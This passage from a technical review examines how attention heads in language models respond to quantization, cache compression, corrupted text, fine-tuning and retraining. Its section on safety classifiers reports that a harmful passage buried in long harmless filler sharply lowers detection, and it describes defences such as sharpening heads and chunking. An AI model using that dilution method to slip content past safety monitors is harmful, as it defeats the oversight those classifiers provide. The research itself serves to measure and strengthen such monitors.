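The same paper shows that scores would have to be scaled up as the text gets longer to keep the effective number bounded. If the target has a score of 1 and all other tokens have 0, multiplying the scores by $\lambda$ achieves this only if $e^{\lambda}$ grows at least in proportion to the length of the text, so $\lambda$ must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the length.

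AdaRoPE lets each head learn its own score multiplier, proportional to $[\ln(1+L/L_{\text{ref}})]^{\gamma}$ once the text length $L$ exceeds a reference length $L_{\text{ref}}$. In models trained from scratch, the average $\gamma$ in every layer after the first was about 0.1. With that value, the multiplier raises the scores by about 15% at sixteen times the reference length, but the target with a margin of 10 would need a 28% increase. These averages include many heads that don't retrieve anything, so they don't show that retrieval heads scale their scores too little.

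Larger scores don't solve the problem by themselves. Wang and colleagues also analyse random scores with no target among them. If the multiplier grows fast enough, the effective number of tokens still shrinks to 1, and all the weight goes to whichever token happened to score highest.

### Rounding errors grow with the keys

Sharp attention needs large gaps between scores, which large keys can produce. Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits by dividing the range between the smallest and largest number into equal steps (255 with 8 bits, 15 with 4 bits and 3 with 2 bits). Doubling every entry of the keys doubles the gaps between scores, but it also doubles the step size and therefore the rounding error in the scores.

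Two heads with the same effective number of tokens can differ in how often rounding makes them lose their target. Suppose two heads each put 0.96 of their weight on a target, but one has 1,000 distractors and a margin of 10, while the other has 100,000 distractors and a margin of 14.6. In either head, the target's weight drops below half if its score falls by more than 3.1. If rounding adds a random error to the target's score with a standard deviation of 10% of the margin, a fall that large is 3.1 standard deviations for the first head and happens about 0.1% of the time. For the second head it is 2.1 standard deviations and happens about 1.7% of the time.

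Attention can be concentrated on a token with a small key, though. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key is much smaller than other tokens' keys. That key attracts attention because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. If the quantizer sets the step size separately for each token, a small key has small rounding errors. Quantization may therefore change attention to a sink less than it changes equally concentrated attention to a needle with a large key.

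In *KVTuner*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) claim more generally that only heads with sparse, concentrated attention are consistently robust to low-precision storage. They plotted attention in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics problems before and after quantization, and found that the heads with large errors typically had diffuse attention. They conclude that streaming heads are generally more robust than retrieval heads.

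The proof covers less than the claim. It shows that rounding leaves every attention weight unchanged if one key dominates so strongly that errors in the other scores don't matter. A dominant key is therefore enough to protect a head, but this doesn't mean that diffuse heads fail, because all of a diffuse head's weights can shift while its output stays nearly the same, as in the example with 1,000 equal weights. The proof also doesn't cover a sparse head whose attention is split between two tokens.

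### One model that fails at four bits

Yang (2026), in *SpectrumKV*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. SpectrumKV sends a KV cache from the machine that processes the prompt to the machine that generates the answer, using 16, 8 or 4 bits per number depending on the token. In one test, Yang assigned the three levels of precision across a 2,048-token text without regard to token importance. Perplexity rose by more than 7,500% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 7.04 to 535.64, but by only 2.7% in Mistral-7B and 2.3% in Gemma-2-9B.

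The failure also appeared in needle tests with 4,096 tokens. At 30% of the full cache size, Qwen2.5-7B found the needle 4.2% of the time with a version that used 4-bit storage, and 52.6% of the time with a version that never went below 8 bits and dropped some tokens to fit the same budget. Gemma found every needle with 4-bit storage.

Yang's explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B concentrates its attention on a few nearby tokens, and that softmax amplifies errors when entropy is low. The argument starts from the valid bound that if no score changes by more than $\eta$, no weight can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\eta}$.

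This bound is the same for sparse and diffuse attention. To account for entropy, Yang derives a second bound for tokens whose scores are close to the highest, and states that it is larger when there are fewer such tokens. But the paper's formula gives a smaller bound when there are fewer. With $\eta=0.1$, it gives a maximum relative change of 0.34 for one dominant token and 0.46 for ten. The derivative also shows that dominant tokens change less. If a token has weight $p$, the relative change in its weight is about $(1-p)$ times the change in its score, or 0.01 times when $p$ is 0.99.

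The measurements don't support the explanation either. Yang computed a Gini index for each model's attention and found 0.911 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.917 for Mistral-7B and 0.866 for Gemma-2-9B. Mistral is slightly more concentrated than the model that failed. The highest value, 0.952, belongs to Qwen2.5-14B, which Yang didn't test at 4 bits but Li and colleagues did. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text with different precision for keys and values:

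| Bits for keys, values | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8 | 9.56 | 6.65 | 8.28 |
| 8, 4 | 9.39 | 6.67 | 8.27 |
| 4, 8 | 220.83 | 6.81 | 8.31 |
| 4, 4 | 235.03 | 6.83 | 8.29 |
| 2, 8 | 1,866.33 | 16.05 | 12.61 |

Qwen2.5-14B hardly changes at 4 bits. The table does support one part of Yang's account. Storing only the values at 4 bits is harmless in all three models, which suggests that the damage comes from the scores.

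The Gini comparison is also weak because Yang added up attention over all layers and heads before computing the index, so a model whose heads each focus sharply on different tokens would look diffuse. The whole failure may also come from a few badly affected layers, as Li and colleagues' results suggest. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.7% with 16-bit storage and 6.6% with 4 bits in every layer. It scored 32.5% when Li and colleagues gave some layers more bits and others fewer, keeping the average at 4. The layers that needed the extra precision were largely the same for different prompts.

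A simpler explanation would be that some of Qwen2.5-7B's keys are unusually large. Yang found that the average cosine similarity between the rounded and original keys was 0.977 in Qwen, 0.979 in Mistral and 0.964 in Gemma, so rounding changed the direction of Gemma's keys most. But cosine similarity ignores length. At 0.977, the error is roughly a fifth of the key's length, so a key ten times as long has an error ten times as large, which makes the error in the score ten times as large too. Li and colleagues describe keys as having strong outliers in particular entries, which widen the range that the steps have to cover. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average relative error of 4-bit keys was 0.196 with one step size per token and 0.081 with one step size per entry position, which isolates the outliers.

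A model would also be fragile if many of its heads gave neighbouring tokens nearly equal scores, and its attention would still look sparse. Neither paper tests this. For now, low attention entropy is a poor predictor of whether a model tolerates 4-bit storage. Yang's practical solution, which doesn't depend on the theory, is to run three needle tests with 4-bit storage on and turn it off if the model fails more than one.

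### Deleting tokens instead of rounding them

Rounding changes a score slightly, but deleting a token sets its score to minus infinity, a change too large for the derivative to approximate. Small score errors barely affect a token with a weight of 0.99, yet deleting that token replaces almost the whole output, as the formula for dropped weight in the section on restricted heads implies.

Yang tested two ways of halving the cache. Storing every token at 8 bits raised perplexity by 2.0% in Qwen2.5-7B and lowered it by 0.1% in Mistral-7B and 0.4% in Gemma-2-9B. Keeping half the tokens at full precision, taken from the beginning and end of the text, raised perplexity by 26%, 22% and 36% in the same three models. In the needle test, Qwen found every needle with 8-bit storage and 47% of them with half the tokens.

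Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, treat compression as a controlled disturbance of the routes attention uses to move information. They wrote short texts about invented people and things so that a model couldn't answer from memory or from repeated clues. Some questions required following a chain of linked entities. Others swapped a pronoun so that the right answer became "I don't know", to test whether the model would invent an answer. They removed up to 90% of the cache in Llama and Qwen models.

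Moderate compression considerably damaged the models' internal representations but left most answers correct. Near 90% compression, invented answers rose sharply in every model. This rise correlated strongly with the share of answer tokens that had disappeared from every head. The result fits the idea that heads provide redundant routes to the same information, and that the model fails when it loses all of them.

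For a token to be lost from every head, the heads must be losing the same tokens. If 256 heads each independently kept a random tenth of the text, the chance that all of them would lose a given token would be $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion. Either the heads rank tokens similarly, as the ProxyAttn experiments found, or the compression method removes the same tokens from many heads.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also describe failures in which the answer tokens remain available. In these cases, too many heads attend to the same tokens, and the model seems unable to use the information that is left. In Llama, heads attend to similar tokens in early layers and diverge later, while in Qwen they converge towards the final layers.

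The threshold may be different for long documents, because the number of tokens left could matter more than the percentage removed. The texts ranged from about 30 to 1,300 words. Removing 90% of a 175-word passage leaves the equivalent of 18 words, while removing 90% of a 100,000-word text leaves 10,000.

### Does attending to fewer tokens make a head more stable?

Removing tokens also removes competitors, so restricting a head might make it less sensitive to noise. Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, give a bound that seems to say otherwise. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest score among the tokens a head can attend to. Up to a constant factor, the total change in attention weights is at most

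$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{L}\ \text{ times the total change in scores for } L \text{ tokens, and }\ \frac{e^{\delta_k}}{k}\ \text{ times for a fixed set of } k.$$

Reducing the number of tokens from $L$ to $k$ makes the denominator smaller, so the bound improves only if the range of scores shrinks by more than $\ln(L/k)$. Going from 100,000 tokens to 1,000 would require a reduction of more than 4.6. When Ram and colleagues extend the bound to the attention layer's output, the token counts cancel and only the range remains. A fixed window therefore offers no general improvement, because the scores inside it can vary as widely as those in the whole text.

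Keeping the $k$ highest-scoring tokens is more promising because their scores tend to be closer together. The bound then has an extra factor of $1+1/\Delta_h$, where $\Delta_h$ is the gap between the lowest kept score and the highest dropped one. If the gap is tiny, a small error can replace a kept token with a dropped one.

Ram and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on eight artificial tasks. On ListOps, which involves nested operations on lists of digits, models that kept only the five highest scores reached 95% training accuracy in 121 passes through the data, compared with 167 for full attention. On another task they needed 6 passes instead of 53. Fixed windows of the same size brought no consistent benefit. These results measure learning speed and performance on new examples of the same task, not how a trained language model responds to noise.

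For a retrieval head, the bound is too loose to be useful. When the target's score is 10 higher than the scores of 1,000 distractors, the bound allows the attention weights to change by about 22 for each unit of change in the scores, although the true figure can never exceed 0.5. Restricting the head to the target and four distractors raises the bound to about 4,400, even though the head becomes far more stable, with the sensitivity of the target's weight falling from 0.04 to 0.0002. A head can therefore become more stable without meeting the theorem's condition for a better guarantee. The most important factor for the retrieval head is whether the restriction keeps the target.

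### How a changed word spreads through the layers

In a whole model, the disturbance spreads beyond one head, because a changed word alters the vectors at other positions and later layers pass these changes on. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks slow this spread. They bound the effect of token $i$'s initial vector on token $j$'s final one by adding up all routes through the layers from $i$ to $j$. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, summed over heads, with an extra term wherever a token keeps its own vector.

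If every head puts 0.8 of its weight on the sink, the other tokens share 0.2. A route through one attention step is then one-fifth as strong as it would be without the sink, and a route through two steps is 1/25 as strong. The sink carries no information about the changed word, because it is the first token and can't attend to later ones.

Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best" in the phrase "the greatest writer in the English language", which kept the number of tokens the same. They compared the vectors at every position and layer before and after the change, with and without the special token that normally begins a text. Without this token, the change spread much more widely, and the attention patterns they plotted were much smoother.

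This evidence is suggestive but limited, since it comes from one word in one paragraph. Removing the first token may also disrupt the model in other ways. In the researchers' own experiments, a model with about 120 million parameters was trained with the special token always at the start. Removing that token eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model this impaired might overreact to a changed word for reasons unrelated to mixing.

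Barbero and colleagues also found evidence in intact models. If sinks limit the spread of changes, they should be more common where there is more mixing, as in longer contexts and larger models. When the team trained small models on the same amount of text with different context lengths, sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at longer lengths. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that put more than 0.8 of their weight on the first token was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Both trends fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that larger models and longer texts leave more heads with nothing relevant to attend to.

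The bound also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it covers changes in what heads copy but not changes in where they attend. For example, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the first token unless the previous token is an apostrophe, in which case it attends sharply to the apostrophe and writes a large value. Most edits to a sentence would leave this head attending to the first token, but adding an apostrophe in the right place switches its output on, even though its attention is highly concentrated in both states.

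## Whether heads keep their behaviour when the text or the model changes

A head's attention can stay equally concentrated while its behaviour changes. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, switches between attending to the first token and attending to an apostrophe. Entropy alone therefore can't show whether a head's behaviour persists. Researchers also have to compare where the head attends, or how much the model depends on it, before and after they corrupt the text, lengthen it or train the model further.

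None of the studies below tests whether the concentration of a head's attention before the text or model changes predicts whether the head keeps its behaviour. Their evidence about sparsity is indirect, and much of it comes from comparing heads with different roles.

### Corrupted text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and recorded how the attention of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small changed. They replaced characters at random, imitated typing errors, swapped tokens or words for random ones, swapped words for synonyms, or shuffled the tokens within one stretch. They set each corruption to 30% strength for the head measurements.

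They subtracted each head's normalised entropy on the clean text from its normalised entropy on the corrupted text, then correlated this change with scores for the head's role. A positive correlation means that heads with higher scores became more diffuse relative to other heads. The copying score measures whether the OV circuit, given a token, ranks that same token among its top five outputs. The table also gives the model's average loss per token, which is 3.92 on clean text.

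| Corruption | Loss | Previous-token score | Induction score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 5.43 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.02 | −0.67 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Typing errors | 7.19 | −0.22 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Random characters | 7.21 | −0.22 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Random words | 7.38 | −0.36 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Random tokens | 8.57 | −0.47 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

Previous-token heads seem to change least when the text is shuffled, which makes sense because every token still has a token before it. Induction heads depend on repeated sequences, which shuffling breaks up. The correlations suggest that induction heads become less concentrated relative to other heads, even though an induction head without a match might be expected to fall back on the first token and become more concentrated. Because the correlations only rank the heads, they can't show whether the induction heads'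 attention spread out or just contracted less than that of other heads.

Previous-token heads have concentrated attention, and induction heads probably do too on ordinary text. If so, two kinds of sparse head respond to the same corruption in opposite ways, and a head's response depends more on its role than on its sparsity. This is a conjecture, because Chan and colleagues report the change in entropy but not its starting value. The correlations also pool all layers, and those within single layers vary considerably.

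To find out which heads transmit the damage, Chan and colleagues used activation patching to restore one head's clean output at a time and measured how much of the rise in loss this reversed. The clean and corrupted texts must have the same number of tokens, so they did this only for random tokens and shuffling. The copying score correlated with this recovery at 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling, while the correlations for scores based on attention patterns were between −0.15 and 0.25. When they averaged the results for each head and controlled for its layer and OV circuit size, the correlations for the copying score were still 0.73 and 0.51.

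Restoring a head's output helps only if the corruption changed that output, so a head that the corruption left unharmed would have a recovery of zero. High recovery is therefore not a sign that a head is robust. The result suggests that copying heads are a main route by which corrupted words affect the prediction. It also suggests that a large change in a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to how much the head contributes to the damage, since the induction score tracks the change but not the contribution.

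The choice of replacement tokens matters as well as the amount of corruption. Chan and colleagues used the model's gradients to find the tokens that would raise the loss most. At a strength of 30%, these replacements raised GPT-2's loss to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens at the same positions. They also changed the hidden vectors more. A head that survives random errors might still fail when someone chooses the words deliberately, but the head measurements don't cover this attack. They also don't cover retrieval over long distances, because GPT-2 small can read at most 1,024 tokens.

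### When the clue moves

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, made smaller and more controlled changes. They studied attention from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In "She liked the marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that the lamb is food. They used two models from the Pythia family, which has many published checkpoints from training. One has 14 million parameters and 24 heads, and the other has 410 million parameters and 384 heads.

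In the smaller model, head 2 of layer 3 gave the clue an average attention weight of 0.76, more than any other head. When Rivière and Trott separated the clue from the noun with a filler phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 attended mainly to "of", the token just before the noun. Head 1 of the same layer still attended to the clue.

An earlier control had not revealed this weakness. Rivière and Trott had compared each head's attention to the clue with its attention to preceding tokens in general, and found that head 2 attended significantly more to the clue. The head did have some preference for clue words, but only when they came directly before the noun.

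When the clue moved two words back, head 2 still attended to the previous token, and its attention apparently stayed concentrated, but it no longer found the clue. Whether it kept its behaviour therefore depends on whether it is described as a previous-token head or as a head that finds the clue. The head with more weight on the clue was the less robust of the two, but one pair of heads in a tiny model can't establish a trend.

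Several heads in the larger model still attended to the clue after it moved. Some also attended to it when it was a verb ("He polished the case") or a noun ("The promise was broken") instead of an adjective. In the smaller model, almost entirely separate sets of heads handled the verbs and the nouns.

Rivière and Trott disabled the QK circuits of selected heads and checked how well the model's vectors for ambiguous words still matched human judgements of meaning. The match worsened about 30 times more in the smaller model than in the larger one. In the larger model's best layer, disabling the six most robust heads did no more harm than disabling other heads from the same layers. Other heads may do the same job, so a robust attention pattern doesn't show that the model relies on the head.

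### Heads that are always active

Changing the surrounding text is a milder test than corrupting it. Wu and colleagues counted a head as active in a needle test if it copied at least one token of the needle. The 12 strongest retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K were active in every test, as were 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads were active only for certain parts of the needle, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park".

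A head can always be active and still have a low retrieval score. For example, a head that copies one token of a ten-token needle in every test scores only 0.1. Because the tests used only three needles, the finding is better evidence that heads keep their behaviour across lengths and positions than across subjects. Lin and colleagues measured copying token by token and found, consistent with this, that a small core of heads did most of the copying and many others copied occasionally.

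Yang and colleagues found that attention distances in Qwen2.5-7B were stable across context lengths, but they relied on a visual comparison of heatmaps and gave no correlation. An average distance also can't show whether a head still finds the right token. A separate test addresses this more directly because it used the same head labels at every length. With half the heads restricted to streaming attention, passkey accuracy was near-perfect in almost all settings from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. However, the passkey test is easy, and the other half of the heads had full attention.

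### Safety classifiers in long texts

A model's performance can fall on longer text even if its heads keep the same labels. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, by hiding a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text. As the total length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful passages detected fell by an average of 50 percentage points.

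Most of the fall in detection came from the harmless filler. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage instead, detection fell by only 18 points. With harmless filler, detection depended strongly on how much of the text was harmful. For user prompts, the classifiers detected 73.7% of harmful passages that made up at least half the text, and 31.7% of those that made up less than 0.5%.

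The researchers then examined attention in six of the classifiers, at the token where the model gives its verdict. As the text grew 128-fold, the average attention weight on the harmful passage fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1. This is much less than the factor of about 128 expected from uniform attention to a passage of fixed length. The 5% of heads that attended most to the passage accounted for between 28% and 52% of the total attention on it.

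To choose heads that remain selective at every length, Chen and colleagues divided each head's attention per token in the passage by its attention per token in the filler. They ranked all $H$ heads by this ratio at each of eight lengths $L$ and averaged the ranks $r_L$ into a stability score:

$$S=\frac18\sum_L\Big(1-\frac{r_L}{H}\Big)$$

Despite its name, this score measures a head's average rank, not its stability. In a model with 1,000 heads, a head that ranks 500th at every length scores 0.5, and so does one that alternates between 1st and 999th. Only scores near 0 or 1 imply stability, because a head can get one only by ranking near the bottom or the top at every length. The score therefore works for selecting heads that stay selective, but not for judging how stable the others are.

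### Sharpening attention by hand

Chen and colleagues also concentrated the selected heads' attention directly by multiplying the heads' scores by a constant before softmax. The table gives the six classifiers' average F1 for unsafe text after this change to the top 10% of heads. F1 penalises both missed passages and false alarms.

| Score multiplier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
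| 1 (unchanged) | 82.7 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
| 1.4 | 84.1 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| 2 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| 3.3 | 82.1 | 70.6 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 |

Doubling the scores adds only one point in short texts but 16 in the longest. This experiment comes closer than the others in this section to showing that concentration itself helps a behaviour persist, because it changes concentration without changing the rest of the model's weights. Very strong sharpening works less well, perhaps because the highest-scoring token is sometimes in the filler.

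The benefit may be specific to these heads, which Chen and colleagues selected because they favour the harmful passage. Sharpening a head that favours the first token would only make it less active. In a related experiment, they multiplied the selected heads' attention to the passage by 8, and detection rose by 6.4 points. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads had almost no effect.

Sharpening also recovers only part of the loss. When the researchers split the longest texts into 256-word pieces and classified each piece separately, the score was 78.1. For those texts, giving the heads less text to search therefore helps considerably more than sharpening their attention.

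### Which heads survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could move a role from one head to another. Wu and colleagues compared retrieval scores (how often a head copies from the needle) between base models and versions that others had trained further. The versions included a Llama-2 model extended to longer texts, a Qwen1.5 chat model and a Mistral model converted into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. The scores of each base model and its variants had a correlation above 0.8.

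The correlation between model families was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining, but the comparison can't show that the families have different kinds of retrieval head. It matches heads by their number within a layer, which is arbitrary, so two models that were identical except for the order of their heads could have a correlation near zero. Comparing separately trained models requires matching heads by what they do.

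Chen and colleagues' test of fine-tuning is more demanding because turning a general model into a safety classifier changes its task. They ran the six classifiers and their base models on the same texts and ranked heads by their attention to the harmful passage. The next table gives the rank correlation across all heads in texts of 32,768 words. The last column converts their overlap measure into the share of each model's top 5% of heads that is also in the other's top 5%.

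| Classifier | Rank correlation | Top heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 0.96 | 63% |
| NemotronGuardV3-8B | 0.88 | 63% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 0.88 | 53% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 0.82 | 57% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.79 | 17% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 0.75 | 23% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens existing retrieval heads without creating new ones. The correlations support this for the heads as a whole, but the overlap supports it much less for the strongest heads. In two of the six classifiers, more than three quarters of the top heads were not among the base model's top heads, although chance alone would give an overlap of about 5%. The new top heads may still have ranked fairly high before fine-tuning, which would explain the high overall correlation despite the low overlap.

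A correlation across all heads can therefore hide changes that matter in practice. Suppose a method uses this ranking from the base model to choose 5% of a classifier's heads for full attention. In those two cases, it would miss most of the classifier's own top heads. Giving full attention to more heads would be safer.

How strongly the top heads attended to the harmful passage changed more consistently than which heads ranked at the top. Chen and colleagues compared each model's own top 5% of heads and found that the classifiers' heads put 1.8 to 5.3 times as much weight on the passage as the base models' heads did.

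### Retraining from scratch

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked whether training the same architecture on the same data from a different random starting point produces the same heads. They tested 26 configurations with 2 to 12 layers. They trained the 12-layer models, which have GPT-2 small's architecture, five times each and the others 50 times each.

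Because head numbers are arbitrary, they matched heads by their attention patterns:

1. Run two of the trained models on the same 100 short prompts.
2. Take a head in one model and write its attention weights for a prompt as one long vector.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and the corresponding vector of every head in the same layer of the other model, and average over prompts.
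4. Keep the highest average, then repeat with all the other trained models and average the results.

Stability was highest in early and late layers and lowest in the middle. In one eight-layer model, it fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was larger in models with more layers. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores slightly but did not change the overall pattern.

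Middle-layer heads were also the least similar to the other heads in their own layer. This complicates the result, because a head that resembles most of its neighbours will have a good match in any retrained model. The method also allows several heads to match the same counterpart. High stability in an early layer may therefore mean that the layer's heads are largely interchangeable, not that each one reappears in the retrained model.

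### Does cosine similarity favour sinks?

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest attention weights, so two heads that share a sink can have high similarity even if their weights differ on every other token. The table compares hypothetical pairs of heads at one position with 50 visible tokens.

| Pair of heads | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Both put 0.8 on the first token and 0.2 on different tokens | 0.94 |
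| Both put 0.2 on the first token and 0.8 on different tokens | 0.06 |
| Both spread their weight evenly over all tokens | 1.00 |
| One puts all its weight on one token, the other spreads it evenly | 0.14 |

The heads in the top row could attend to entirely different content and still count as a near-perfect match. Very diffuse attention also raises the score. A high score is hardest to reach for heads that concentrate on content, because they must attend to the same tokens.

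Bali and colleagues compare complete attention matrices, including the first token, so attention sinks could bias their scores. If sinks were most common in early and late layers, they could produce the dip in the middle layers' scores. But work on other models has found strong sinks in middle layers. If the same is true here, sinks would raise those layers' scores, and the real dip would be deeper than the measured one. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show how sinks affect the dip.

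Prompt length also affects the measure. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, because every head has to put all its weight on the only visible token at the first position, so any two heads agree there. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token at every later position, their similarity is $1/T$ for a prompt of $T$ tokens, which is 0.20 at 5 tokens and 0.02 at 50.

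The same bias could affect the finding about weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. Training with AdamW, an optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, made heads clearly more stable in the models with 8 and 12 layers and in all the models without MLP layers, while perplexity stayed nearly the same. Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This negative correlation appears in almost every configuration, but the perfect correlations in two-layer models are uninformative because a line always fits two points.

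Larger query weights can concentrate attention by widening the gaps between scores. Heads in these layers may be less stable because they are more concentrated, and weight decay may make heads more alike by making them more diffuse. This would count against the idea that sparse heads are more reproducible, but Bali and colleagues compare stability with weight size, not entropy. Weight decay could also make training settle on the same roles more often.

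### Are the unstable heads the important ones?

Bali and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time and measured how much perplexity rose. In deeper layers, zeroing less stable heads tended to raise perplexity more than zeroing other heads in the same layer. If this pattern is real, the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in a retrained model. However, the correlations within layers were small and noisy, and each was calculated from at most 16 heads.

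Resting heads alone could produce this correlation. They all attend mainly to the first token, so they would look stable, and removing them would do little harm. Heads that retrieve content would look less stable and matter more. The correlation would then reflect the difference between resting and working heads, and would be little evidence of whether retraining preserves the roles of the working ones.

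The models' residual streams were more similar across retrainings than their heads were. This fits the idea that different sets of heads can produce much the same information. The comparison isn't exact, because Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure, with a different scale, for the residual stream.

### A role that moves to another head

A role can also move between heads during a single training run. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how Pythia models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", so some head has to carry the plural number of "keys" to the end of the phrase. They studied one 1-billion-parameter model and ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter model.

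The models learned agreement early. The larger one was 99.0% accurate after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps and 94.8% accurate at the end. To find the heads responsible, Yao and colleagues used mean ablation and also patched activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects.

At step 2,000, two heads in layer 15 carried almost all the information. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it stayed so until the end of training. One of the layer 15 heads remained as a weaker second route. A list of the important heads made at step 2,000 would therefore have been largely wrong for the finished model, even though the model's accuracy had changed little.

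The smaller models changed too. In all 11 runs, at least one of the three leading heads changed between step 2,000 and the end. A change in a weak third head was enough to count, but the leading head also often changed.

The MLP neurons that computed information about the subject persisted better than the heads that moved it. In the larger model, Yao and colleagues identified 21 neurons at step 18,000 that accounted for at least half of the effect at the subject's position, and 18 of them were still in the corresponding set at the end of training. As the layer-13 head took over, neurons that had worked with a layer-15 head gradually began to work with it.

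The "sparsification" in the paper's title refers to the shrinking number of neurons in the circuit, not to concentrated attention. In the final 1-billion-parameter model, swapping the outputs of 18 neurons and the layer-13 head produced 83% of the change in preference that came from changing the subject itself. On Wikipedia sentences the figure was 82%, although the researchers had found the circuit using artificial sentences. A circuit can therefore work almost equally well on different text even if the model did not use it earlier in training.

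This is compatible with the high correlations Wu and colleagues found after fine-tuning. Their base models had finished pretraining, whereas the change of heads in the larger Pythia model happened in the first eighth of its training. Roles may settle as pretraining continues. The two studies also examine different roles, so retrieval heads might form earlier or move less than heads for grammar.

### How one could test concentration directly

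Chan and colleagues had to measure each GPT-2 head's entropy on clean text before they could calculate how much it changed. Directly testing whether these starting values predict which heads keep their behaviour would therefore need little new computation.

The change in entropy would be a misleading measure for this test, because a normalised entropy of 0.05 can fall by at most 0.05 but rise by up to 0.95. If corruption gave every head a random new entropy, the most concentrated heads would show the largest increases and look the most fragile. It would be better to measure how much each head's output changes, or how closely its attention patterns on clean and corrupted text match with the first token excluded.

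The comparison should also use heads with similar roles. Otherwise, previous-token heads could make sparsity itself look protective, because they are concentrated and also withstand shuffling, which they do by relying on position. One should also not expect a linear relationship between entropy and robustness, and a simple correlation could miss the particular sensitivity of heads that split their weight between two tokens.
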